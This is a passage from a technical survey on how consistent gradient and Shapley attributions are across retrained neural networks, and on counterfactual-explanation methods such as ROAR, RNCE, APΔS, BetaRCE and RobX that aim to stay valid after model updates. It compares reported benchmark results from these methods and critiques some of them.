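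Keeping only the part of each gradient that points along the data manifold fixes the problem for gradients. In the example, both gradients then become $(1,1)$. For removal-based methods, the equivalent is filling in missing features from their conditional distribution given the remaining features. This always fills in savings of 1 for an applicant with an income of 1, and if the data average zero, both models have Shapley values of $(1,1)$. Under conditional removal, the maximum in the bound of Lin and colleagues is only over the data manifold. They confirmed the advantage of conditional removal on synthetic data, using logistic regressions built to agree closely on the manifold.

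One drawback of conditional removal is that it gives savings a score of 1 for a model that ignores them, which some users would call wrong. The conditional distribution is also hard to estimate, and if it changes quickly from one applicant to the next, the scores can become more sensitive to small changes in the input.

People can also use this freedom away from the data to change a model's attributions on purpose. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) uses a theorem from differential geometry which says that a function fixed on the data manifold can be extended beyond it with any derivatives perpendicular to the manifold. Researchers have used this to alter networks so that their gradients highlight chosen features while their predictions stay the same. Others have kept SHAP and LIME, a similar method, from revealing a model's reliance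 on a sensitive feature. Lin and colleagues note that removing features conditionally can expose the hidden feature, because the altered behaviour lies at inputs that conditional removal never uses.

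## Whether smoother networks give more consistent attributions

Two models can make identical decisions and still have unrelated gradients, but ordinary retraining might not change the gradients that much. Black, Leino and Fredrikson measured how much it changes them. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks with different random seeds and another 500 that differed only in which training example was missing. They drew 24 networks from each group, computed saliency scores for every test input, and compared the scores between all 276 pairs of networks within each group.

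The table gives the average Spearman correlation ($\rho$) and top-5 overlap. As a baseline, the "different inputs" columns compare the scores of different test inputs within a single network.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | $\rho$, new seeds | $\rho$, one example removed | $\rho$, different inputs | Top-5, new seeds | Top-5, different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 3 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
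| Seizure | 3 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Adult | 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

On German Credit, two networks with different seeds share an average of 1.35 of their five highest-scoring features, compared with 1.0 for two different applicants scored by the same network. On Adult, networks with different seeds share more than four of the five.

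On Seizure, a new seed changes the ranking of features about as much as switching to a different brain recording. Yet the networks are about 98% accurate, and all 24 give the same prediction for 94% of the test recordings. The 178 features are consecutive readings of one signal, so neighbouring features probably carry nearly the same information, and networks can rely on different ones without losing accuracy.

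Depth can't be the whole explanation for low agreement, even though the two datasets with the least agreement also had the deepest networks. Black, Leino and Fredrikson also tested image classifiers, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical saliency maps. For images of bowel tissue, two networks' maps of the same image scored 0.82, and one network's maps of different images scored 0.18. These 50-layer networks all started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which probably kept their gradients similar. For pictures of clothing, much smaller networks started from random weights, and changing the seed altered the maps more than changing the picture did: two networks' maps of the same picture scored 0.25, and one network's maps of different pictures scored 0.50.

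### Averaging several models

A lender can make attributions more consistent by training several networks and averaging their scores, without smoothing any single network. Black, Leino and Fredrikson built ensembles of 5 to 20 networks and found that, on average, this doubled the agreement between attributions.

A simple model explains why this works. Suppose each network's scores are the sum of a part that all networks share and an independent part of its own. If the correlation between two single networks is $r$, the correlation between two averages of $n$ networks is

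$$r_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

On German Credit, the Pearson correlation between seeds was 0.28. From this, the formula predicts 0.66 for averages of five networks and 0.89 for averages of 20, so most of the gain comes from the first few networks.

Averaging networks also makes the function smoother, because the gradient of the averaged output is the average of the individual gradients, whose independent parts partly cancel. Under the same assumptions, the gradient of a 20-network average on German Credit would be about 44% shorter than a single network's. The local Lipschitz constant $K$ would therefore tend to fall as consistency rises, without either causing the other. A correlation between $K$ and consistency across models could arise in the same way.

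The averaged scores don't quite explain the ensemble's decision, because the ensemble takes a majority vote. If three networks give logits of 0.1, 0.1 and −1, the applicant is approved by majority vote, but the average logit is −0.27, which would mean a refusal.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson also let an ensemble abstain when a statistical test can't rule out a tie. At the 5% level, even a unanimous vote of five networks fails this test, and an ensemble of 20 needs at least 15 votes for one class. With this rule, whenever two ensembles both made a prediction for a test input, they agreed. The guarantee covers only predictions, but abstaining also made attributions more consistent on German Credit, because it left out the applicants on whom networks disagree most. The 20-network ensembles abstained on 16.5% of test applicants in German Credit and on about 1% to 4% of inputs in the other datasets.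 The German Credit applicants left out would still need a decision and an explanation from another source.

### How a small constant could fix the gradient

A lender can move a counterfactual to a smoother part of the input space, but an attribution has to explain the network's output for the applicant's actual input. To make the network smoother around that input, the lender would have to train a different network.

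A small $K$ alone doesn't stop two gradients from pointing in opposite directions. It becomes informative if the logit also has to rise by a certain amount. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient along the straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input $x$, which integrated gradients multiplies by the feature differences. The average slope along that line is

$$s=\frac{f(x)-f(b)}{\|x-b\|}$$

and $\bar g$ must have a component of exactly $s$ in the direction of the line. Since $\bar g$ can't be longer than $K$, its component perpendicular to the line is at most $\sqrt{K^2-s^2}$. For two models with the same $s$ and the same bound $K$,

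$$\|\bar g-\bar g'\|\ \le\ 2\sqrt{K^2-s^2}$$

The closer $K$ is to $s$, the less the models' average gradients can differ in direction. If $s$ is 95% of $K$, each model's average gradient lies within about 18° of the line, so the two gradients are at most about 36° apart. If $s$ is half of $K$, they can be up to 120° apart. Rescaling the logit changes $s$ and $K$ by the same factor, so these angles stay the same.

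The two linear models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ reach the bound on data where income always equals savings. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, both logits rise by 2 over a distance of 1.41, so $s=1.41$. With $K=2$, the bound allows the gradients to differ by up to 2.83, which is the distance between $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. If training lowered $K$ to 1.41 without reducing the rise, the gradient could only be $(1,1)$, and every retrained model would give income and savings equal scores.

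Weight decay pushes a linear model in this direction. The models $2x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$ give the same outputs on the data, but the squared weights sum to 4 in the first and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours the second, which uses both features. Weight decay therefore gives the linear model the unique minimum that the fine-tuning bound by Meyer and colleagues requires, but deep networks generally have many minima.

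Weight decay can also reduce a deep network's $K$ just by shrinking the logit, which doesn't affect attribution rankings. Testing whether weight decay makes attributions more consistent therefore requires comparing the attributions themselves, or at least comparing $K$ with the rise in the logit.

### The 1-Lipschitz experiment

*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) compared the attributions of ordinary networks with those of networks whose global Lipschitz constant is at most 1. It used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The ordinary networks were ResNet-18s, a standard 18-layer image classifier. The 1-Lipschitz networks had three convolutional layers and used regularisation that limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

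They split the photographs into five equal parts and trained five networks of each kind, leaving out a different part each time. Any two networks of the same kind share three quarters of their training images, so their training sets differ by much more than a single example. For each photograph, they compared the attribution from the network that had not trained on it with the attributions from the other four. The stated distance between two attributions is $1-|\rho|$, which is 0 for identical rankings and, because of the absolute value, also 0 for completely reversed rankings.

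Fel and colleagues sorted these distances into two groups. One contains the cases where both networks classified the photograph correctly, and the other contains the cases where only one did. They computed two scores from them. MeGe, short for mean generalizability, uses only the cases where both networks were right:

$$\mathrm{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\text{average distance}}$$

It is the closer of the two to consistency, since it rises as attributions for the same input become more alike.

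ReCo, short for relative consistency, measures how well a single threshold $\gamma$ separates the two groups:

$$\mathrm{ReCo}=\max_\gamma\big[\mathrm{TPR}(\gamma)+\mathrm{TNR}(\gamma)-1\big]$$

Here TPR is meant to be the share of both-right distances that fall below the threshold, and TNR the share of one-right distances that fall above it. ReCo is 1 if the threshold separates the two groups of distances perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. ReCo is based on the idea that two networks that contradict each other shouldn't have the same explanation.

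| Attribution method | Based on | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged along a line | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| RISE | Outputs for randomly masked images | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | 0.64 | 0.67 |
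| Grad-CAM++ | Last convolutional layer | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The increases for saliency and SmoothGrad are very large. Fel and colleagues report that MeGe also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++. They conclude that 1-Lipschitz networks give more stable and trustworthy explanations.

### What the scores measure

A higher ReCo doesn't necessarily mean that attributions agree more. If the correlation between two networks' attributions is always 0.3 when both networks are right and 0.1 when only one is, a threshold separates these cases perfectly, so ReCo is 1 even though the attributions barely resemble each other. ReCo is 0 if the correlation is 0.9 in every case, because no threshold can separate the cases, yet the attributions are highly consistent. When two networks disagree, their maps may also be for different classes, so it would be unsurprising for the maps to differ.

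ReCo may also depend on accuracy, a dependence Fel and colleagues wanted to avoid. They describe the score as balanced accuracy, which divides by the size of each group, but their printed formulas divide by the number of distances on each side of the threshold. If 80% of the both-right distances and 25% of the one-right distances fall below the threshold, balanced accuracy gives a score of 0.55, however large the groups are. The printed formulas also give 0.55 with 100 distances in each group, but they give 0.37 with 100 both-right and 20 one-right distances. It is unclear which version produced the results.

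MeGe should be the better evidence, but the reported values don't match its definition. A distance of $1-|\rho|$ can't exceed 1, so MeGe can't be lower than 0.5, but for the ResNet-18s saliency scored 0.45 and SmoothGrad 0.46. The calculation must have differed from the description, perhaps by using another distance. The direction of the change could still be right, but the scores can't be converted into correlations and compared with those of Black, Leino and Fredrikson.

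### Was it the smoothness?

Rescaling a ResNet-18's logits would also give it a constant of 1 without changing any ReCo or MeGe score, so the constant itself can't be the reason for the improvement. If smoothness helped, it did so by changing the shape of the function the network learned. A network that can't be steep has to raise its logit gradually between classes, which could bring the average slope $s$ closer to $K$. Fel and colleagues did not report slopes or gradient norms, so their results don't show whether this happened.

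The constraint also did not limit curvature, and limiting curvature is what keeps gradients close when outputs are close. The 1-Lipschitz networks used parametric ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a learned number instead of setting them to zero, so their gradients still jump at zero. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes a separate stability measure, the local Lipschitz constant of the explanation itself. For saliency, that constant is essentially the curvature, so a network can be 1-Lipschitz and still score badly on it.

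The two kinds of network also differed greatly in architecture. One had 18 layers with shortcuts between them, and the other had three convolutional layers, average pooling and a single output layer. In the tabular experiments, networks with one or two hidden layers had far more consistent saliency scores than those with three, without any Lipschitz constraint. The small image network might also have given consistent attributions without the constraint.

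RISE never computes a gradient, yet its ReCo rose from 0.52 to 0.84, which hints that the difference goes beyond gradients. The 1-Lipschitz networks may have responded to masked images more similarly. Either a simpler architecture or a smoother function could explain this. The results for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are harder to interpret because both methods build their maps from the last convolutional layer, and the third layer of a small network represents quite different things from the last layer of a ResNet-18.

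Fel and colleagues matched the two kinds of network on accuracy, at $78\pm4\%$, which removes an obvious confound. But ResNet-18s usually exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, so these networks were less accurate than is typical. The comparison also includes only five networks of each kind, regardless of how many photographs they classified.

A cleaner experiment would train the same three-layer network with and without the constraint, on the same images with several seeds, and report plain rank correlations for the inputs that both networks classify correctly. Varying the strength of the constraint would show whether consistency rises steadily as the networks become smoother. If it did, measuring $s/K$ and the curvature could indicate which of them mattered.

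### Larger networks and a newer measure

Fel's thesis also reports ReCo scores for ResNet-50s on 50 classes of ImageNet: 0.20 for saliency, 0.16 for integrated gradients, 0.02 for SmoothGrad and 0.59 for RISE. These were ordinary networks, and the comparison with 1-Lipschitz networks covers only CIFAR-10, so it remains open whether the large improvements would carry over to bigger images and models.

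The same experiments also tested SmoothGrad, which smooths the explanation instead of the network. For the ResNet-18s, SmoothGrad's MeGe was 0.46, against 0.45 for plain saliency. For the ResNet-50s, it was 0.36, against 0.40. Even with the doubts about how MeGe was calculated, these results don't suggest that SmoothGrad's noise made the rankings of ordinary networks much more consistent.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a family of reliability scores, one of which covers changes to the model. Like MeGe, this score equals $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between attributions from successive versions of a model. The definition allows those versions to be networks retrained with new seeds, but the experiments compare successive checkpoints of a training run. Each checkpoint inherits most of its weights from the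 one before, so a good score doesn't imply that attributions would stay similar if the network were retrained with a new seed.

Some of the results are also hard to believe. On two of three datasets, randomly generated attributions drifted less between checkpoints than integrated gradients did (0.44 against 0.93 for Norwegian electricity demand). One of the reported distances for SHAP is −0.29, which is impossible for a distance. Sengupta and colleagues also point out that a method that returns the same scores for every input and every model would be useless but perfectly reliable by their measure.

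Their experiments don't compare smoother networks with less smooth ones, and their theory uses a different kind of smoothness. Their bound, like the one by Meyer and colleagues, depends on how sensitive the attribution is to the weights, which $K$ doesn't determine. In a linear model, for example, the saliency scores are the weights, so they move exactly as far as the weights do, whether $K$ is 0.1 or 100.

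## Which model changes local smoothness protects against

Local smoothness limits the effect of changing the input, but an update changes the model's weights, and some updates change them much more than others. Kostrzewa and Zięba sorted the changes a deployed model might undergo into eight families and measured how each altered the predictions of small neural networks on four tabular datasets.

| Family | Changed models | Predictions changed | Average change in probability |
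|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled data | Training set redrawn from itself with replacement (a bootstrap) | 4.92% | 0.039 |
| New architecture | Different width and depth | 4.69% | 0.038 |
| New seed | Different initial weights, same data and settings | 4.57% | 0.036 |
| Changed labels | 1%, 5% or 10% of training labels flipped | 3.69% | 0.045 |
| Training settings | Different optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% | 0.028 |
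| Added data | 25% to 100% of a reserved pool added | 2.18% | 0.017 |
| Deleted data | 1%, 5% or 10% of training records removed | 1.87% | 0.014 |
| Perturbed weights | Random noise of at most 0.001 to 0.05 per weight | 0.95% | 0.007 |

Every family except the one with new seeds used the base model's seed. A lender who deletes records and also changes the seed should therefore expect more disagreement than the deleted-data row shows. Flipping labels changed the probabilities most but changed fewer decisions than resampling did, probably because random label noise mainly makes a network less confident.

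### Small changes to every weight

For small perturbations, there is a direct link between smoothness and consistency. Let $W$ be the first layer's weight matrix and $g$ the gradient of the logit with respect to the values that enter the first layer's ReLUs. By the chain rule, the input gradient is $W^\top g$, and the gradient with respect to the weights in $W$ has norm $\|g\|\|x\|$. Since $\|W^\top g\|\le\|W\|\|g\|$,

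$$\|\nabla_W f(x)\|\ \ge\ \frac{\|x\|}{\|W\|}\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$$

Wherever the logit is steep in the input, it is also sensitive to the first-layer weights. If $\|x\|=3$, $\|W\|=1.5$ and the slope with respect to the input is 2, the weight gradient has a norm of at least 4, and moving these weights by a distance of 0.1 can lower the logit by about 0.4.

Looking for a flatter region avoids this source of fragility, but a flat region can still be fragile. Consider

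$$f(x_1)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)+0.1$$

The two neurons cancel, so the logit is 0.1 everywhere and $K=0$. If an update raises the second neuron's input weight from 1 to 1.02, the logit at $x_1=1$ falls to −0.1 and the decision changes.

Several methods limit the movement of the weights directly and never compute $K$. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced one called ROAR. It looks for the counterfactual $x'$ that minimises

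$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_{w+\delta}(x')\big)+\lambda\,c(x,x')$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that is large when the model refuses $x'$, $c$ is the cost, and $\Delta$ contains the allowed changes to the weights $w$. ROAR alternates between two steps. It finds the change $\delta$ that does the most damage to the current candidate, then moves the candidate to reduce that damage.

In a linear model whose weights and constant can each move by at most $\rho$, the worst change lowers the logit by

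$$\rho\,(\|x'\|_1+1)$$

With $\rho=0.1$, a counterfactual at $(3,1)$ needs a margin above 0.5. The required margin grows with the size of the feature values and doesn't depend on the model's slope.

For a neural network, ROAR perturbs a linear approximation of the model, so it relies on the network being close to linear around the counterfactual. Where it isn't, the counterfactual may fail even on the base network. On wine-quality data, Kostrzewa and Zięba found that 27% of ROAR's counterfactuals failed on the base network.

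Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on ROAR's extra cost, but it is too loose to be useful. One of its terms is $D\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(1/\eta)}$, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two inputs and $\eta$ is the chance that the limit fails. At 95% confidence this term is $1.22D$, which is more than the $D$ that any counterfactual can cost at most. If the model approves the average person, the other terms raise the limit further. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps ROAR's formulation and proposes new algorithms for solving it.

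### Checking every model or a sample of them

ROAR searches for the worst model change but doesn't prove that it has found it. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, prove a bound on the worst case by replacing each weight with an interval and computing the range of possible outputs. If the lowest output is still an approval, so is the output of every model whose weights lie within the intervals.

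In the original toy network, a counterfactual at $(1.5,1)$ has a logit of 1. Suppose every weight and constant can move by up to 0.05. The first neuron's value then lies between 1.325 and 1.675, and the second neuron stays off. The logit is at least $0.95\times1.325-0.55=0.71$, so the counterfactual is safe. If the weights can move by up to 0.2, the second neuron can switch on and the logit can fall to −0.30, so the method can't certify the counterfactual.

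For deeper networks, Jiang and colleagues compute the range with mixed-integer linear programming, which can represent each neuron's on or off state exactly. Their RNCE method returns the nearest training example that passes the test, so it finds a certified counterfactual whenever the training data contain one. The certificate applies only if the new model has the same architecture and no weight leaves its interval.

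Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide exactly whether the intervals contain both a model that classifies the counterfactual as approved and one that classifies it as refused. The problem is in NP because anyone who has two such models can confirm the answer quickly by running them.

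Deciding whether the intervals contain an approving model is as hard as any problem in NP. The proof turns a logic formula into a network. For each variable in the formula, one weight's position within its interval produces a signal near 1 for "true" or near 0 for "false". One part of the network checks that every signal is close to 0 or 1, and another evaluates the formula. The output reaches one half only if the signals pass the check and the formula is true. The intervals therefore contain an approving model exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

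This is a worst-case result, and real networks may be easier. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

Marzari and colleagues instead proposed APΔS, which draws 1,378 random models from the intervals and accepts a counterfactual if all of them give it the desired class. If more than 0.5% of the models in the intervals gave it a different class, the chance of drawing 1,378 that all give the desired one would be below $0.995^{1378}=0.001$. (The paper prints the 0.5% as 0.05 instead of 0.005.) Sampling was slower on the small networks that Kostrzewa and Zięba tested, where APΔS took 3.9 seconds per request on average and RNCE took 0.26.

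A random sample of models almost never includes the worst one. In a linear model with 20 features, all equal to 1, whose weights can each move by up to $\rho$, the worst change lowers the logit by $20\rho$. If the weights instead move independently and uniformly at random within that range, the logit change has a standard deviation of only $2.6\rho$. Because APΔS tests randomly sampled models, it can accept counterfactuals with much smaller margins than an interval certificate requires. In tests by Marzari and colleagues on four datasets, its counterfactuals were 10% to 64% closer to the original inputs than interval-certified ones. After retraining on more data, all of the APΔS counterfactuals remained valid on three datasets and 94% did on the fourth, but the tests used only one retrained network per dataset.

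Searching until a candidate passes also favours candidates that pass by luck. On the wine data, APΔS returned a counterfactual for 99.8% of requests. When Kostrzewa and Zięba retested the counterfactuals on a fresh sample of perturbed networks, only 78% of requests had one that passed.

### Similar functions with very different weights

Limits on weight changes poorly describe the effect of a new random seed, because networks with very different weights can make nearly the same predictions. For example, swapping the toy network's two hidden neurons, along with their output weights, changes two of the weights by 2 but leaves every output the same.

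Kostrzewa and Zięba found that briefly updating a network with new records from breast cancer data moved no weight by more than 0.008. Networks trained from different seeds on resampled data differed from the base network by up to 0.7 in a single weight. When they gave APΔS intervals this wide on the breast cancer and diabetes data, it found no counterfactuals in 30 attempts.

Marzari and colleagues also proved that bounded weight changes need not be "naturally-occurring" as Hamman and colleagues defined the term, and vice versa. In one example, a counterfactual's output is 0.52, but its average output over all networks with weights within 0.3 of the original's is 0.5199. This violates the definition, which requires the two to be exactly equal, though the gap is too small to matter to a lender. The neuron swap is a more practical example because it changes no output but exceeds any limit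 on weight changes below 2.

Smoothness can still help when the model is retrained with a new seed. If the old and new models agree at a record near the counterfactual, the anchor bound limits how much they can differ at the counterfactual itself. The bound doesn't require the models to have similar weights, but it relies on the new network being smooth near the counterfactual. The base model's $K$ is a less reliable predictor of that smoothness if the lender moves to a wider or deeper network.

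### Learning from retrained models

BetaRCE needs no assumption about weights or smoothness, because it counts how many retrained models give a candidate counterfactual the approved outcome. The lender chooses which changes to sample, such as new seeds or resampled data, and the guarantee covers only those. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* tested BetaRCE on kinds of change it had not sampled. Counterfactuals built for new architectures or resampled data usually remained valid under new seeds as well. They transferred less well to resampled data, where robustness sometimes fell by as much as 4 percentage points.

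BetaRCE must run its retrained models on every candidate. Kostrzewa et al. avoid this with CROCE. They train 40 models on resampled data and record the models' average probability of approval for each training example. A normalising flow, a generative model that can compute how likely an input is, then learns what typical records look like at each level of average approval. To find a counterfactual, CROCE looks for a small change that makes the applicant's record typical of records with an average approval probability of at least $\gamma$.

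The average approval probability can differ from the share of models that approve. It can be 0.7 when barely more than 40% of the models approve, if those models are certain and the rest are just below one half. CROCE also has no formal guarantee, since it relies on the flow having learned the pattern correctly. In the paper's hardest test on HELOC, 97.7% of CROCE's counterfactuals survived with $\gamma=0.9$, compared with 79.2% of BetaRCE's, but CROCE's required larger changes (an average $\ell_1$ distance of 3.25 against 1.86).

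PSCE, Duell and Fan's Bayesian method, samples weights from a single model's weight distribution instead of retraining. It searches for realistic inputs whose probability of the desired class is high on average and varies little across the sampled weights. Because a model update changes the weights, this variation is closer to the effect of an update than the variation across nearby inputs that RobX and T-Rex measure.

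PSCE's guarantees assume that the weight distribution barely changes. Besides the bound on the average probability described earlier, Duell and Fan prove that an update raises the probability's variance by at most $6\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence between the old and new weight distributions. A probability's variance cannot exceed 0.25, so this bound is useless once $D$ reaches about 0.0035. The updates in their main test kept $D$ well below that, but they changed only the last layer and used a very low learning rate.

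### A change aimed at one counterfactual

All of these methods can fail if someone designs the new model to invalidate a particular counterfactual. Hamman and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem that for any model and any counterfactual, there is a similar model that invalidates the counterfactual. Their proof constructs this new model by copying the base model everywhere except at or around the counterfactual, where the new probability is one minus the old one. A counterfactual with 90% confidence drops to 10%, and a test set can reveal the change only if it contains a point in the altered region. The base model's smoothness does not prevent this, because the abrupt change is in the new model.

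A limit on the new model's slope rules out thin spikes. Suppose the new model refuses a counterfactual with margin $m$, so that the two logits differ by at least $m$ there. If the models' local Lipschitz constants are $K$ and $K'$, the logits still differ at distance $r$ by at least

$$m-(K+K')\,r$$

The models must therefore disagree everywhere within a distance of $m/(K+K')$. With $m=2$ and $K=K'=1.5$, this distance is 0.67, and a narrower spike would need a larger $K'$. The definition of naturally-occurring change excludes arbitrarily thin spikes because it puts a common limit on the Lipschitz constants of all the new models.

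The designer of the new model only has to match the old one at real records, and the nearest of these may be far from the counterfactual. A wide dip in the new model's output could fit between the records and go unnoticed, even if the output changes gradually. Smoothness protects against a change aimed at the counterfactual only if there is a record nearby on which the two models have to agree.

Interval certificates cover deliberately chosen changes as long as every weight stays within its interval. Guarantees based on sampling don't cover such changes, because whoever designs the change can pick one of the rare models that the sample missed. The adversarial weight changes that Turbal and colleagues used against T-Rex on the FICO data show how much this limitation matters.

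### Eight methods tested on the same changes

Researchers have usually tested each method against the kind of change it was built for, so their results are hard to compare. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six robust methods and two simple ones on the same changed models. For each dataset, they trained five base networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They then made 25 changed networks from each base network for every family of changes, for a total of 1,000 per dataset. They did not use these changed networks to generate or tune the counterfactuals.

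The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals still valid, averaged over all eight families, with the distance in brackets. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical deviation from its median. RBR guards against shifts in the data distribution. RobX appears twice because it ran with two thresholds for its stability score, once with the median score of approved training examples and once with the stricter 90th percentile.

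| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter-style search | 67.8 (1.16) | 58.6 (0.45) | 60.2 (0.31) | 52.1 (0.44) |
| Nearest approved example | 94.8 (1.55) | 85.9 (1.20) | 82.0 (0.72) | 83.1 (0.86) |
| RBR | 77.1 (1.10) | 81.7 (0.54) | 76.5 (0.33) | 66.8 (0.49) |
| ROAR | 94.9 (1.23) | 93.2 (1.31) | 93.1 (0.41) | 92.7 (0.48) |
| APΔS | 58.5 (0.69) | 83.5 (0.28) | 95.7 (0.24) | 94.7 (0.36) |
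| BetaRCE | 97.0 (1.86) | 99.3 (1.13) | 97.1 (0.53) | 97.8 (0.92) |
| RNCE | 98.5 (1.57) | 97.9 (1.34) | 98.9 (0.86) | 99.2 (0.95) |
| RobX, median | 99.9 (1.92) | 100.0 (1.36) | 99.9 (0.80) | 100.0 (0.96) |
| RobX, strict | 100.0 (2.62) | 100.0 (2.32) | 100.0 (1.30) | 100.0 (1.37) |

These percentages cover only counterfactuals that worked on the base network. ROAR's figure on the wine data falls from 93.1% to 67.8% when all requests are counted.

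The averages hide large differences between families. On the breast cancer data, APΔS kept 94% of its counterfactuals under perturbed weights, 16% under new architectures and 11% under new seeds. The Wachter-style search, which has no protection, kept 50% under new seeds and 96% under perturbed weights, so surviving small weight perturbations is evidently a weak test.

APΔS did much better on the wine and HELOC data, probably because its intervals were wider there. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the width by measuring how far brief updates moved the weights, and the weights moved roughly five times as far on wine and HELOC as on the breast cancer data. APΔS therefore had to find counterfactuals that could withstand larger changes.

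RNCE's certificates covered weight changes of only 0.005, but at least 95% of its counterfactuals remained valid in every family on every dataset. Marzari and colleagues similarly found that all their certified counterfactuals remained valid, even though retraining moved the weights 2 to 26 times as far as their interval certificates allowed. In these experiments, certification seems to have worked mainly by selecting points well inside the desired class.

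ROAR's results depend heavily on how researchers set it up. On diabetes data, the share of its counterfactuals that still worked after the model changed was 14% in tests by Marzari and colleagues, about 41% in the paper that introduced BetaRCE, and 91% in this benchmark. On HELOC, Hamman and colleagues found that 86% still worked after retraining with new random seeds. The counterfactuals' average $\ell_2$ distance from the original inputs was 1.91, more than six times that of T-Rex:I's counterfactuals, which were also more consistent.

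### How much of RobX's success comes from smoothness

RobX is the only method in the benchmark that scores how much the output varies around a counterfactual, so its survival rate of at least 99.4% in every family looks like strong evidence for local smoothness.

RobX also moves its candidates towards training examples, and that alone could explain the result. The nearest approved example provides a comparison, since it also comes from the training data but doesn't have to pass a stability test. On diabetes, wine and HELOC, it did 14 to 18 percentage points worse than RobX with the median threshold, whose counterfactuals were only 11% to 13% further away. Proximity to the data is therefore not enough. The slightly larger distance is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, so the stability test probably contributes.

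It is less clear that smoothness is what makes the test useful. A candidate also needs high confidence to pass, however flat the output is. RNCE also selects training examples, but it tests them against changes in the weights and does not measure variation across inputs. RNCE came within about 2 points of RobX's median setting on every dataset, at similar distances on three of them. Both tests reject training examples close to the decision boundary, which probably accounts for most of their advantage over simply choosing the nearest example.

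RobX's near-perfect record also depends on its threshold. On HELOC, the median setting required a score of about 0.74. With a threshold of 0.5 and the same neighbourhood size, *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* found that only 81% of RobX's counterfactuals survived resampling and 89% survived new seeds. Kostrzewa et al. used the lowest threshold that worked on the base model and found that 79% survived a harder form of resampling, in which the new models were trained on a separate pool of records.

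In their logistic regression results on HELOC, only 43% of RobX's counterfactuals stayed valid under the same resampling when it used its lowest threshold. The highest threshold raised this to 99.6%, but it also raised the average $\ell_1$ distance between inputs and their counterfactuals from 1.30 to 4.68. Because the logit of a logistic regression is equally smooth everywhere, the improvement must have come from a larger margin rather than a smaller $K$.

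The benchmark doesn't show whether smoothness adds anything in deeper networks, where slopes vary more from place to place. It didn't include Stable Neighbor Search or T-Rex, its networks had only 64 hidden neurons, and it didn't measure $K$. To isolate smoothness, the comparison at equal logit margins should be run separately for each family of change. If the anchor bound explains the benefit of smoothness, a small $K$ should help most with new seeds and resampled data, where the new network is likely to be about as smooth as the old one. It should help less when the architecture changes, and least when new data move the true threshold for approval.
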